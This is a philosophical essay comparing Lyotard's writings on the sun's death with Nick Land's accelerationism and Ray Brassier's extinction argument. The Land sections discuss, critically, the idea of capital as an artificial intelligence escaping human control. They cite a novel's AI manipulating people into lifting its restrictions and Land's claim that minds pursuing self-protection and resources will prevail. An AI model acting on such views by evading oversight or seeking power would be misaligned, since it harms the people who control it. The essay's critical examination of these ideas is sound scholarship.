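# Lyotard's Death of the Sun in Nick Land's Accelerationism and Ray Brassier's Nihil Unbound

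## Lyotard on the death of the sun, capital and the two senses of the inhuman

Solar death, in the work of the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998), is the end of the sun and of all thought that still depends on the Earth. Lyotard placed it 4.5 billion years in the future and returned to it in essays and lectures of the late 1980s and early 1990s. He also told a story in which technology and capitalism are the latest stage of a process, as old as life, through which matter on Earth becomes more complex and prepares to leave before the sun fails. Two younger philosophers addressed similar themes. Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capital as an artificial intelligence freeing itself from human control. Ray Brassier, in *Nihil Unbound* (2007), used the certainty of extinction to argue against the doctrine that we can think reality only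 in relation to a thinker. To judge what either owes to Lyotard, we need to know what Lyotard himself held, which takes some working out because he seldom speaks in his own voice in these essays.

Lyotard began as a political militant. In 1954, as the Algerian revolution against French rule started, he joined Socialisme ou Barbarie, a group of dissident Marxists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018) counts some fifteen years of activism from that date. He is best known for *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), a report on the state of knowledge for the government of Quebec, which described the postmodern attitude as disbelief in metanarratives. These are grand stories, such as the emancipation of humanity through reason, that people tell to justify knowledge and give history a goal. Because the solar essays also tell a grand story, some readers concluded that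 he had contradicted his earlier position.

### Two voices on thought after the sun

The main text is "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?", the opening chapter of Lyotard's lecture collection *The Inhuman* (1991; French original 1988). It consists of two speeches, which Lyotard labels HE and SHE.

HE accuses philosophers of living off questions that never get an answer. These questions seem inexhaustible, but they will last only as long as somebody is there to ask them, and the sun is already a little past the middle of its life. Philosophers usually reply that to think a limit one must be on both sides of it, so whatever thought recognises as finished continues in that thought. HE accepts this for human death, which leaves other people behind to think about it. Even in novels about nuclear war, one survivor is left to tell the story. But after the sun dies, nobody will be left to think about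 its death or know that it happened. HE therefore calls solar death the only serious question facing humanity, and adds that everything is dead already if thought dies out with the sun. In the rest of the speech, HE looks for a way for thought to survive.

The proposed way to survive the sun's death starts from a very broad definition of technology. A material system counts as technical if it filters information useful to its survival, stores and processes that information, and acts on its surroundings to keep itself going. Single-celled organisms already do this. On this view, humans are an instance of technology rather than its inventors. They differ from other organisms in having a larger memory and a language that can take its own rules as its object. The body is the hardware and language is the software. Solar death will destroy the hardware, so the task is to build other hardware that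 can run the software on energy available anywhere in the cosmos. "Without a body" means only without the human organism. HE claims that research in every field, from dietetics to particle physics, already serves this end, whatever the researchers think they are doing, but the only evidence HE offers is that the results would be useful.

HE also objects to the programme with an argument Lyotard takes from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence. Computers of the time worked through binary logic and explicit rules, whereas human thought tolerates vague data, notices what lies at the edge of a situation, and finds its way by analogy, as the eye does in a field of vision. This part of the essay has dated. *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* remarks that the essay's description of thought working without preset codes would now fit deep learning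 rather well.

SHE asks for more than flexible pattern recognition, so her speech has aged better. A surviving thought would need a body in the sense that a perceiver has one. Someone looking at an object sees one side and knows there are others, and writers likewise stop with most of what they might have said still unsaid. SHE wants the machine to have this sense that there is always more. SHE also requires it to suffer. For her, thinking mostly means suspending the mind's habits and waiting for something it could not have selected from a list, as a calligrapher empties the mind before moving the brush. This hurts because people are comfortable with what they already think. A machine that felt no discomfort at the gaps in its memory would have no reason to start thinking. Finally, SHE requires sexual difference, which she treats as a lack in body and mind that no knowledge can fill and that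 keeps desire, and therefore thought, going endlessly.

The demand for suffering is the best of the three, since it raises a real question about what would make an artificial thinker start thinking. The demand for sexual difference is the weakest. SHE admits she doesn't know whether the difference goes as deep as the argument needs, and even if thought depends on some incurable lack, sex need not be its only source. SHE grants that technical development continues a process much older than humanity, which humans carry along without driving, and she never says that the escape is impossible. She warns instead about what will have escaped, saying that without the body's kind of complexity, the pilot of the spaceship Exodus "will still be entropy".

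### The sun, the Earth and negentropy

HE speaks of an explosion, and Lyotard's later "A Postmodern Fable" speaks of a nova. The philosopher Ashley Woodward corrects both in *The End of Time* (2012), noting that the sun has too little mass for a nova. In roughly five billion years it will run short of hydrogen, swell into a red giant and later shrink to a white dwarf. Woodward follows the astronomers K.-P. Schröder and Robert Cannon Smith, who calculated in 2008 that the swelling sun will swallow the Earth, even though the sun will lose mass and the Earth's orbit will widen as a result. Their result is sensitive to how much mass the sun sheds and how strongly tides drag on the Earth, so the Earth's fate is less certain than the sun's.

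Life on Earth will end long before then. The sun brightens by about a tenth every billion years, and common estimates are that Earth will become too hot for oceans and complex life in one to two billion years. Lyotard's 4.5 billion years is thus a fair estimate for the sun but far too long for the biosphere. This correction doesn't undermine HE's argument, which requires only some date after which no earthly thinker remains. But it does separate the end of life on Earth from the death of the sun, which Lyotard treats as one event. For about three billion years between the two, the sun will shine more brightly than today on a planet where nobody can live, and anything able to live elsewhere in the solar system could still use its light.

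What the light supplies is more than energy, because the Earth sends back to space almost exactly as much energy as it absorbs. What changes is the entropy, a measure of disorder, or more precisely of how widely energy has spread itself over the possible states of a system. A simple estimate of the entropy that travels with heat is the energy divided by the temperature at which it flows:

- 1,000 joules of sunlight, from a solar surface at about 5,800 K, bring in 1,000 / 5,800 ≈ 0.17 J/K.
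- The same 1,000 joules, leaving as infrared radiation at the Earth's effective temperature of 255 K, take out 1,000 / 255 ≈ 3.9 J/K.

(A full treatment of radiation multiplies both numbers by about 4/3 and leaves their ratio, roughly 23 to 1, as it was.) For every 1,000 joules that pass through, then, the Earth can export about 3.7 J/K more entropy than it takes in. A plant that builds sugar out of carbon dioxide and water lowers the entropy of those materials, and pays for it out of this margin. So does the animal that eats the plant, and so does a factory that burns coal, which is old sunlight in storage. Nuclear and geothermal power are exceptions, but small ones so far. Negentropy, in Lyotard's usage, is this local growth or upkeep of order in a system that draws energy from outside and sheds disorder to its surroundings. The second law of thermodynamics says that entropy cannot fall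 in an isolated system, and it permits such pockets of order because the Earth is not isolated. Once the sun has faded to a white dwarf the margin shrinks to almost nothing, and any surviving system will need another star or some other source. (Other stars run down too, in what physicists call heat death, on which Brassier relies.)

The numbers give the amount of order that sunlight can sustain, but they don't show that any order will appear or increase. The Moon receives the same sunlight per square metre and radiates it away at a comparable temperature, yet no cell has ever formed there. A history of growing complexity has to add to the physics a tendency that carries matter from one stage to the next, as Lyotard's fable does.

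### The fable and its hero

"A Postmodern Fable" appeared in *Moralités postmodernes* (1993), translated as *Postmodern Fables* (1997). Its hero is energy, or more exactly the tendency of some energy to form improbable organised systems. In the fable, molecules combine into living cells about four billion years ago. The cells at first reproduce by splitting into near-copies. Sexual reproduction then mixes two genetic codes, so offspring vary more and some are more likely to cope if conditions change. Natural selection eventually produces humans, a system Lyotard calls as unlikely as a four-legged creature that stands on its hind paws.

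Language is the turning point in the fable. It can recombine its elements without limit and refer to itself, so its speakers can record how they do things, criticise the method and improve it. Tools begin to improve in the same way, each generation building on the last. The Neolithic and industrial revolutions provide new sources of energy. Forms of society then compete much as organisms did, and liberal democracy wins because an open and adaptable order exploits energy better than a fixed hierarchy. The only remaining obstacle is the death of the sun. Research turns towards rebuilding or replacing the human body so that the brain can run on whatever energy is available in the cosmos, and Lyotard's list of the fields involved runs from astronautics to sports technology and experimental literature. Lyotard does not describe what finally leaves the Earth. He writes of "the Brain and its Human",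 in that order, and leaves open whether what departs will be alive.

The fable's liberal democracy stage is suspect. Natural selection works on cells and organisms because their descendants inherit their traits, but Lyotard's fable gives no comparable account of how constitutions reproduce. It also dates from shortly after the fall of the Berlin Wall, when it was easy to mistake liberal democracy's recent victory for a law of nature. Lyotard chose this weakness on purpose, as shown below.

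### Capital and the growing monad

Lyotard says little about money in the fable. He discusses it in an earlier lecture, "Time Today", which he gave in July 1987 and reprinted in *The Inhuman*. There he borrows from the philosopher Leibniz, who ranked beings, or monads, by how much of the world each one retains. A material point ranks lowest because it passes on whatever hits it and retains nothing. God ranks highest because he retains everything, including the future, and so has nothing to learn. The more a system between these extremes can retain, the more it can do between a stimulus and its response, and the less any event can surprise it. Lyotard describes the world's computers and data networks as a monad of this kind, which is constantly growing more complete and whose memory belongs to nobody.

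Money does something similar with time. Suppose that X hands over goods today because Y will pay in a year. X agrees only if the payment is almost certain, so a future event governs a present one. The risk grows with the delay, and the parties can estimate it and put a price on it. Lyotard concludes that money is stored time, which its owners keep to forestall the unexpected. The money still free matters most to capital, since it can be used to organise the future. Some of it funds research, where proving results requires ever finer instruments. These instruments become new goods, which bring in money and restart the cycle at a higher level of complexity. In this sense capital belongs to the negentropic process. Lyotard calls it "the effect, observable on the earth, of a cosmic process of complexification", and the desire for profit may be no more than the form that process takes in a human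 nervous system.

In physical terms, this is only an analogy. A bank balance is not a store of low entropy, and a firm that insures itself against every risk is no further from thermal equilibrium than a reckless one. Using the word "complexification" for both physical and economic processes obscures this difference.

Lyotard then disowns this account. A few pages after calling capital a cosmic effect, he tells his audience how foreign the Leibnizian hypothesis is to his own way of thinking. In the introduction to *The Inhuman*, he describes "development", his name for the technological and capitalist drive towards complexity and efficiency, as a process that inserts a new intermediary between any two things already in relation, to make the relation more reliable and more capacious. Development has no human purpose and no goal, only a limit, which is the life of the sun. Lyotard presents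 this as the hypothesis by which scientists, managers and politicians justify what they do. Here too, he says that he does not adopt the hypothesis, because it lets metaphysics back in under the guise of physics.

Lyotard's disavowal is not quite complete. In the numbered theses that follow it in "Time Today", which he offers as his own position, he again describes the negentropic process as the "ultimate" motor behind the search for profit. He writes "appears" and "one could go so far as to say", and puts scare quotes around the key words, but a reader who missed the disclaimer could understandably think he meant the claim literally.

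### The two inhumans

Lyotard's alternative rests on two meanings of "inhuman", which he insists on keeping apart. One is the system of development. Human interests are already secondary to it, and it may eventually replace humans. The other is the part of a person that the person never masters (childhood, suffering, desire). Thought and art come from it.

Lyotard illustrates this with education. Kittens become cats within hours, but children have to learn to be human, which means that nature has not programmed them. He thinks some of the helplessness of childhood remains in adults, whereas the usual view is that they outgrow it. Otherwise, he could not explain why adults still struggle to conform, why they criticise their institutions and want to escape them, or why societies maintain institutions as odd as literature and philosophy. *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* quotes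 Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology, who describes this remainder as something that no calculation or statistics can reduce.

The two senses of the inhuman conflict in practice. Development saves time and keeps only the information it will use again, whereas writing and reading in search of what childhood left behind are slow. For Lyotard, development has removed the hope of an alternative system, and the only politics he can still think of is resistance to the inhuman of development in the name of the inhuman of childhood. He also admits that he was mistaken to believe that the system could take over from this inner remainder of childhood and express it. He very likely has his *Libidinal Economy* (1974) in mind, which makes the admission relevant to Land, who drew on that book.

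SHE's demands in the dialogue, for a body that perceives, a capacity to suffer and the lack that goes with sexual difference, are demands for the inhuman of childhood. SHE is asking the engineers whether they mean to take it with them.

### Whose story is it?

Woodward collects several reasons Lyotard gave for why the fable is not a metanarrative. It is materialist throughout, and treats even consciousness as an effect of language, itself a material system. It presents time as a succession of physical events, not as a history that ends by recovering what it lost at the start. It does not aim at emancipation. Nobody can hope for its outcome, since humans will probably not be there to enjoy it. Its hero is energy, which has no knowledge or desires, whereas a metanarrative has a subject such as the soul, the proletariat or Humanity.

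The reason about the hero is the most convincing and the one about emancipation the least. A story in which something precious escapes from fire into the heavens is still much like a story of salvation, and Woodward acknowledges that Lyotard himself, in another essay, "The Grip", traced the fable back to the desire for emancipation. Woodward calls the fable "post-metanarrative", the form that the dream of emancipation takes once people have stopped believing in its older versions.

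Woodward's larger claim is that Lyotard presents the fable as a fantasy of the system and opposes its values. The textual evidence for this is good. An earlier version opens with "The system said", and the fable appears in a section of the book called "System Fantasies". Lyotard calls it a rumour, and at the close asks readers only to reflect on it. *The Fading of the Postmodern*, Peter Caws's sceptical review of the French edition, quotes a passage in which Lyotard describes the story as something like a dream that the postmodern world has about itself and cannot admit to. Lyotard also explained that he was making the enemy as strong as possible to find out what resistance could still hold. That is why liberal democracy triumphs in the fable, as it would if the system were telling the story.

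Lyotard objects to what the story would justify. If all that counts is how efficiently a system turns energy into order, then people who contribute little are a burden. "Time Today" concludes that it would seem reasonable to abandon, or even destroy, populations that are useless to the growing monad, such as those of the Third World. Woodward adds that the story has no place for what makes human life worth living. This strategy attacks the story's values without disputing its facts. It works on readers who had not noticed where the story leads, but offers little argument against someone who sees the consequence and accepts it.

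Caws doubts that there was much to unmask. He sees the fable as ordinary modern science with some science fiction added, and argues that scientists never needed a metanarrative to justify their work. That is fair to most scientists, but some people do tell the story sincerely. Charles Jencks, a theorist of postmodern architecture, offered the universe's growth in complexity as a new metanarrative that could orient a global civilisation. Woodward finds closely related stories among the transhumanists, who want to transcend the human condition through technology. The philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson thought Lyotard himself was telling the story sincerely.

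Woodward's position in that disagreement is the stronger one, at least for the fable. The case is less clear for "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?", where no system introduces the story and SHE grants most of it. The phrase "solar-death thesis" therefore needs care. Lyotard did believe that the sun will die and that earthly thought will die with it. HE claims that every attempt to think solar death fails, and SHE does not dispute this. Lyotard attributed to the system the hypothesis that technology and capital are matter's preparation for escape, and he said more than once that it was not his own.

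## Nick Land and the CCRU: capital as an artificial intelligence escaping human control

Nick Land (born 1962) himself asserted much of what Lyotard had attributed to the system. In essays of the early 1990s, he described capitalism as a self-reinforcing process that uses human beings to assemble an artificial intelligence they will not control. He taught philosophy at Warwick from 1987 to 1998, and Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier later collected his essays in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). Land borrowed from Lyotard, but from a book that Lyotard wrote long before he wrote about the death of the sun.

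### The Lyotard of 1974

Lyotard broke with Marxism in *Libidinal Economy* (1974), which treats an economy as an arrangement of desire as well as of goods. He denied that capital had left any need or community unspoiled for a revolution to recover. Many Marxists believed that one remained, because they thought capital exploits people from outside. In the book's most notorious passage, Lyotard claims that the English poor who went into the mines and factories enjoyed the destruction of their bodies and of their old peasant identity, even though industry forced it on them. He gives little evidence for this. He lost friends on the left over the book, and later called it his evil book.

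*Libidinal Economy* also found a second group of readers. Iain Hamilton Grant, a former student of Land's, published an English translation in 1993. In 2010 the critic Benjamin Noys gave the term accelerationism its present meaning, the view that we should intensify the disruptive tendencies of capitalism and technology. He counted *Libidinal Economy* among its sources. Another was *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, which mattered far more to Land.

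Land quotes Grant's translation in "Machinic Desire" (1993), where he credits "the Lyotard of 1974" with moving the unconscious from hidden depths to the surface of the body. In the passage he quotes, Lyotard compares a regulated economy to Freud's model of the mind. Both register each disturbance as a departure from a reference level, or zero, and then cancel the departure. Land objects that Lyotard recognises only feedback that restores balance. For Land, zero marks the threshold at which a system stops being what it was. He is more approving in "Meat" (1995), where he quotes Lyotard's description of capital as a "positive delirium" that puts authorities and traditional institutions to death.

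Neither quotation concerns the sun. The index to *Fanged Noumena* lists Lyotard only for "Machinic Desire" and omits "Meat", so it can't be used to establish what Land had read. But the three essays that set out his theory of capital, "Circuitries" (1992), "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown" (1994), never mention solar death. Land does write about the sun in his book *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), but he takes the idea from the French writer Georges Bataille. Bataille's sun gives out more energy than living things can use, and they have to squander the surplus, whereas Lyotard is concerned with a future shortage.

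Land comes closest to Lyotard's fable in a passage of "Machinic Desire" on the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first replicators were clay crystals, which built carbon molecules as components until those molecules took over and the clay dropped away. The roboticist Hans Moravec added that machines may now replace us in the same way. As in the fable, one form of organised matter serves as scaffolding for the next. Land cites both men for this idea, and on present evidence its likeness to Lyotard's fable is a parallel rather than a borrowing. Woodward suggests that Lyotard, who taught in California in the 1980s, may have picked up his own version from the futurists there. If so, the two philosophers drew on the same milieu, which could explain the likeness without either having borrowed from the other.

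### Deterritorialisation without its counterweight

Deleuze and Guattari used the term deterritorialisation for the loosening of people, goods and desires from fixed social codes. Capitalism depends on this loosening because it needs money that is free to buy anything and workers with nothing to sell but their labour. In Deleuze and Guattari's account, capitalism also ties what it has loosened back down, chiefly through the family and the state.

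Land's early objection to this compromise came from the left. In "Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest" (1988) he argued that capitalism draws in the labour of the poor while keeping them at a distance, with apartheid as the model for the modern nation state. He expected a militant feminism to break this arrangement, but by 1993 he expected the market to do it. In a passage of *Anti-Oedipus* that he would quote for decades, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path might be to go further with the market and "accelerate the process". Land turned their tentative question into a programme of "ever more uninhibited marketization". He thought they had lost their nerve when they warned in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) against dismantling order too suddenly.

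Land rebuilt the idea in the language of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, switching the heating off when a room gets too warm. In positive feedback, a change produces more of itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. "Circuitries" criticises engineers since Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, for treating positive feedback as a fault that soon exhausts itself. Land adds a long-range kind that does not exhaust itself, because the system redesigns itself as it grows. He gives the plainest economic version in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), where he describes commerce and industry as stimulating each other in a runaway loop. Trade pays for machinery, and machinery makes goods that widen trade. He equates negative feedback with territorialisation and says that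 accelerationism has only ever been about the opposite, deterritorialisation.

The loop is real, and economic historians describe something like it more soberly. Land adds that nothing need stop it. According to Mackay and Brassier's introduction to Land, he reasons that an organism's or a society's need to keep itself alive sets no limit on a process that merely passes through it. That may allow for endless acceleration in principle, but it gives us no reason to expect it. A runaway process also needs fuel and working parts, and it stops if it wrecks the society that supplies them before it has replacements.

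### An invasion from the future

"Circuitries" argues that thinking is about to leave the human brain. Land compares brains to medieval villages, cramped places where something began that could not develop there. Industrial capitalism separated labour from particular craftsmen and places, joined it to machines and made it something factories could buy by the hour. Land expects the same to happen to intelligence. In Lyotard's dialogue, HE wanted to organise this migration to save human thought, and SHE asked what would be lost. Land's essays have no counterpart to SHE, because he doesn't think the human part is worth saving.

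In "Machinic Desire", Land also claims that what looks to us like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. One model for this is *The Terminator*, in which a machine travels back in time to secure its own victory. Another is William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), in which an artificial intelligence manipulates people into removing the restrictions on it.

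Some of this can be read soberly. Investors act today on what they expect tomorrow, so the future does, in a sense, shape the present. Lyotard makes a similar point when he describes money as stored time, except that for him money protects against the unexpected. Land writes that quantities of money stand in for the unknown, and so let the future affect the present. Lyotard's description fits insurance, and Land's fits venture capital.

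The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, formed at Warwick in 1995 around Land and Sadie Plant, a theorist of technology and feminism, and the university soon disowned it. All three essays predate the unit, so it did not invent their theory of capital. Its circle included the critics Mark Fisher and Kodwo Eshun and the musician Steve Goodman. According to Spike Art Magazine, its interests included jungle music, esotericism and eventually a lot of amphetamines. Its emblem was an occult number diagram called the Numogram. The group's most useful contribution was to give the sober reading a name, "hyperstition", meaning fictions that help to make themselves real. For example, a story about thinking machines excites engineers and investors, who then build such machines. No message has to travel backwards in time, because people already know the story.

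Mackay and Brassier say Land came to see creating hype as a goal of his own writing. This makes his texts hard to assess, because an essay meant to bring about what it describes need not be accurate when it appears. The CCRU also extended the theory from economics to geology, through a myth in which the Earth's formation was a trauma that living things still carry.

### Does capital resemble an AI, build one, or amount to one?

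Land moves freely among three claims that need different evidence. The claim that capital resembles an AI is easy to support. As the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945, buyers and sellers each know a little about what they need and what they can make, and prices combine that knowledge into a signal that nobody designed. Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of production, and in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê suggests to him that his account owes something to Hayek's predecessors in the Austrian school. But an ant colony also processes information without a planner, so the resemblance is too loose to show whether capital has aims of its own or could escape human control.

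The claim that capital builds AI has become much stronger since the 1990s. "Meltdown" describes how the need to pay wages gives firms a constant reason to replace human work with machines, first in physical work and then in perception and judgement. Private investment now pays for the most capable AI systems, and any company that slows down risks falling behind its competitors. Land deserves credit for seeing this early, but he leaves out the public universities and military agencies that kept AI research going for decades when it made no money. Capital also builds many other things, so the fact that it builds AI does not show that it was always headed there.

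Land's talk of an invasion depends on the third claim, that capital *is* an AI. His best argument for it is the principle in "Machinic Desire" that things "are exactly as they operate". On this view, if capital learns, adapts and improves itself, it makes no sense to ask whether it is really intelligent. The principle is defensible, but it counts against him when applied to capital as it exists, because capital now operates through people who want things, work and enforce contracts, and much of its intelligence is theirs. Land concedes the point in "Meltdown" when he calls capital's human features a symptom of underdevelopment. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of Land's concept of capital, likewise credits him with following real tendencies of capitalism but doubts that capital breaks free of human subjectivity in the way he celebrates.

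The invasion from the future fills this gap. If capital will one day produce a machine intelligence that needs no people, and that intelligence reaches back to direct its own construction, then the whole history of capitalism is already its work, and capital has been an AI from the start. Without this backward causation, the claim is only a forecast that capital will build an AI. Hyperstition cannot replace it, because when expecting AI leads to AI, humans do the expecting.

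Land's later writing changes the argument but doesn't close the gap. In "Teleoplexy" (2014), whose title combines purpose and complexity, he describes instruments that first serve human purposes and end up setting their own. He also says that accelerationism has a real object only if capitalisation is a natural and historical process in its own right. This conditional claim is more careful than anything in "Meltdown". In the 2017 introduction, Land is less careful and says that anything able to keep social acceleration going will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". He uses this against Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who in 2013 had proposed to accelerate technology and leave capitalism behind. He wins the argument by definition. If "capital" means whatever accelerates, then a socialist state that accelerated would count as capital, and we would have learned nothing about banks, firms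 or markets.

### Can intelligence serve any goal?

A machine intelligence that escapes human control might still pursue the goal its makers gave it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A very intelligent machine could devote itself to calculating digits of pi. Land rejected this thesis on his blog Xenosystems. He agreed with his opponents that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources, protect itself and become more intelligent, but concluded that these are the only drives that matter in the long run. He argued that whatever pursues intelligence for its own sake will out-compete anything that uses intelligence as a means to another goal, such as calculating pi.

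The conclusion doesn't follow, because Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible and Land's argument is about which would win a competition. Both could be right. Land's argument is also weak as a prediction. The pi machine has as much reason as its rival to become more intelligent, since intelligence will get it more digits. It can grow just as fast while keeping its goal. Land would have to show that having a further goal slows a mind down. It might, if protecting the goal through each redesign takes resources, but he doesn't estimate how much.

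### Decades instead of billions of years

Lyotard's deadline is 4.5 billion years away and is set by physics. Land's is decades away and is set by the acceleration of the process he describes. If Land is right, no human thinkers will be left when the sun dies. The shorter deadline also changes the politics. Lyotard could still recommend slow reading and writing as resistance, whereas Land argues in 2017 that the time available for deciding anything is collapsing. Land also risks being wrong by a known date, as Lyotard never did.

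"Meltdown" lists the thresholds through which modern history is supposed to pass: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one. The gaps still to come (half a year, a quarter and so on) add up to one more year, so the series ends in 2012, the year that Mackay and Brassier give for the moment when Land's circuit reaches infinite density.

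The pattern matches a particular kind of growth. Suppose some quantity *x* doubles at every threshold. Then *x* = *C* / (2012 − *t*), where *t* is the year and *C* is a constant, and the rate of growth is *x*² / *C*. Ordinary compound growth, at a rate proportional to *x*, gets very large but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth proportional to *x*² does. (Land calls the curve logistic, which is odd, since a logistic curve levels off.)

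Land does not say what *x* is, and he takes the dates from powers of two rather than from any measurement. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of almost this form to actual data on world population. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population that day was a little over eight billion, because birth rates had been falling for decades. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for labelling photographs, set off the boom in deep learning. An admirer of Land might cite this in defence of his date, but although it was an important event, it did not make history infinitely dense.

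His vaguer forecast has proved much more accurate. In 1992 Land wrote that it might be "a few decades" before artificial intelligences surpassed biological ones. By late 2026, 34 years on, AI has solved mathematical problems that the best human specialists could not, though it still falls short of people at other work. Few philosophers were saying anything so accurate in 1992. In "Meltdown", Land was also right to favor networks that learn over systems of hand-written rules. But he wrongly expected AI to emerge unplanned across networks before any laboratory had it, when in fact it came out of laboratories that planned and funded its development. His most famous sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", gives no date, so it cannot be proved wrong.

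### Land's readers in Silicon Valley

From 2022, some people in the technology industry called themselves effective accelerationists and opposed political or moral checks on AI. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* compares Land's 1993 claim with their views and with the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which the investor Marc Andreessen calls for an endless "techno-capital upward spiral". Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and names him among the manifesto's patron saints.

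The founders of effective accelerationism also spoke of a technocapital singularity, a phrase from the opening of "Meltdown", but they argued mainly from thermodynamics. They held that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, so civilisation ought to grow. This is almost Lyotard's fable, meant seriously, though nothing suggests that they got it from him. They also borrowed selectively from Land. Andreessen promises abundance for human beings, whereas Land, by then a writer of the anti-democratic right, sees them as the process's "temporary host".

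Land's more recent interviews mostly restate the theory. Coconote's undated *Notes on Theory Underground Interview with Nick Land* record him repeating that capitalism is artificial intelligence and dismissing the *Star Trek* picture of a future arranged around people. In the conversation with Lê, held after Xenosystems had closed, he agrees that asking whether he is for acceleration is beside the point. That is consistent with a process nobody controls, but it is hard to reconcile with his politics, which blames democracy for getting in the way, and with his 1990s essays, which urge readers to press on, since urging them would be pointless if the outcome were certain.

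### Ansell Pearson's objection

Keith Ansell Pearson, who taught philosophy at Warwick alongside Land, made the most direct criticism of this way of describing capital, but he aimed it at Lyotard. In *Viroid Life* (1997) he complained that Lyotard grants capital an autonomy it does not have, along with a life force and a purpose. He said this flatters the system by presenting advanced technology as a mere continuation of natural history. Woodward replies that Ansell Pearson has taken Lyotard's fable literally.

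The reply works for "A Postmodern Fable", where the system is the narrator. It is weaker for "Time Today", the text Ansell Pearson was discussing, because Lyotard's disavowal there is incomplete. Land cannot be defended this way. He is fond of fiction, but in 2017 he repeats the claim in expository prose, without the system as narrator.

Land can partly answer the objection about purpose. In "Circuitries" he describes a causality that runs backwards without aiming at anything, and he despises planning. Growth for its own sake is hardly a purpose in the ordinary sense. Yet an intelligence that arranges its own past so that it will come to exist is pursuing an end, whatever Land calls it. Ansell Pearson also points out that natural selection does not favour complexity as such, and that simple organisms often do better than complicated ones. The origin of life therefore gives no general reason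 to expect machines to replace us.

The charge about autonomy is the strongest. States define property, enforce debts, rescue banks and fund research that no investor would. Land treats all this as slowing the process, but much of it keeps the process running. Ansell Pearson's objection holds against the claim that capital is already an autonomous intelligence. It is weaker against the forecast that capital will become one, because each job that passes from a person to a machine reduces the human involvement on which the objection relies.

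## Ray Brassier's argument from extinction against correlationism

Ray Brassier (born 1965) took his doctorate at Warwick in 2001, three years after Land left. He shares Land's hostility to philosophies that put human beings at the centre. Le (2018) argues in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science* that both men treat our future extinction as the condition for thinking about a reality that doesn't depend on us. Land looks for that extinction in the workings of capitalism and Brassier in cosmology.

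Brassier wrote *Nihil Unbound* (2007) to push nihilism to its conclusion, whereas most philosophers who write about nihilism treat it as a threat to the meaning of life and look for a defence. He gave his reasons in *Ray Brassier interviewed by Marcin Rychter* (2011). Before modern science, people who found life meaningless did so because they could not understand God's plan. Modern nihilism arises because we understand galaxies, molecules and organisms far better than our ancestors did, and our explanations no longer include a purpose. Existentialists replied that human consciousness could supply the missing meaning, but Brassier thinks science has begun to explain consciousness without purpose too. He also told Rychter, "I am a nihilist precisely because I still believe in truth," rejecting Nietzsche's conclusion that truth disappears along with meaning and leaves only fictions that help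 or harm life.

Truth in this sense requires a world that is the way it is whether or not anybody thinks about it. Many philosophers since Kant have denied that we can make sense of such a world, and Brassier argues against them in the last chapter of the book, "The Truth of Extinction". The chapter reworks his 2003 essay "Solar Catastrophe: Lyotard, Freud, and the Death Drive".

### Correlationism and the arche-fossil

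In *After Finitude* (2006), which Brassier translated into English, the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux gave the name "correlationism" to the view Brassier opposes, that we can reach thinking and being only in relation to each other, never separately. Consider a stone on the ocean floor that nobody has ever seen. Most people would say that it has a certain mass regardless of us. A correlationist need not deny this, but would interpret it as a claim about what someone would find if they weighed the stone. The correlationist would add that when we try to describe the stone apart from all thought, we are still thinking about it. Meillassoux traces this position to Kant, for whom a claim is objective if it holds for every thinking subject, whether or not it matches something outside all of them. Phenomenologists, who study how things appear to consciousness, make consciousness the link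 between thinking and being, while many analytic philosophers give that role to language.

Meillassoux's objection starts from what he calls the arche-fossil, a material that carries evidence of a time before life on Earth, such as a radioactive isotope or the light of a very old star. A crystal that forms with uranium-238 and no lead slowly gains lead as the uranium decays. If it now holds *D* atoms of that lead for every *P* atoms of uranium, its age is

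*t* = (1/λ) ln(1 + *D*/*P*),

where λ, the decay constant, is about 0.155 per billion years. A ratio of 1.03 gives 4.56 billion years. (Geologists compare several isotopes, mostly in meteorites, but the principle is the same.)

Meillassoux then asks whether the Earth formed 4.56 billion years ago. He expects correlationists to answer both yes and no. They will say yes as far as science goes, since anyone who repeats the measurements will get the same result. As philosophers, they will add that the Earth formed then *for us*, because an event before all thinkers cannot have been the correlate of any thought at the time. For Meillassoux, this addition ruins the scientific statement, which is about what happened then, not what geologists agree on now. He concludes that we must give up either the arche-fossil or the correlation.

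Brassier agrees with Meillassoux's conclusion but thinks a correlationist can escape his argument. According to Woodward, Brassier objects that Meillassoux relies too heavily on the order of events in time. If a rock falls on the far side of the Moon while nobody is watching, a correlationist can easily say that an observer in the right place would have seen it. The same answer seems to cover the formation of the Earth, which is distant in time instead of space. Meillassoux replies that the two cases differ, because thinkers existed when the rock fell but not when the Earth formed. But it is only a contingent fact that the Earth came before thinkers, and Meillassoux himself holds that everything, including the structure of time, could have been otherwise. Brassier wants an argument that doesn't depend on such a fact, and he looks for one in the future extinction of thinkers.

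### The argument

Brassier does not set out his reasoning in numbered steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. All thought will end.
2. No later thinker will exist to register that end.
3. So thought cannot absorb its own extinction as one more of its correlates.
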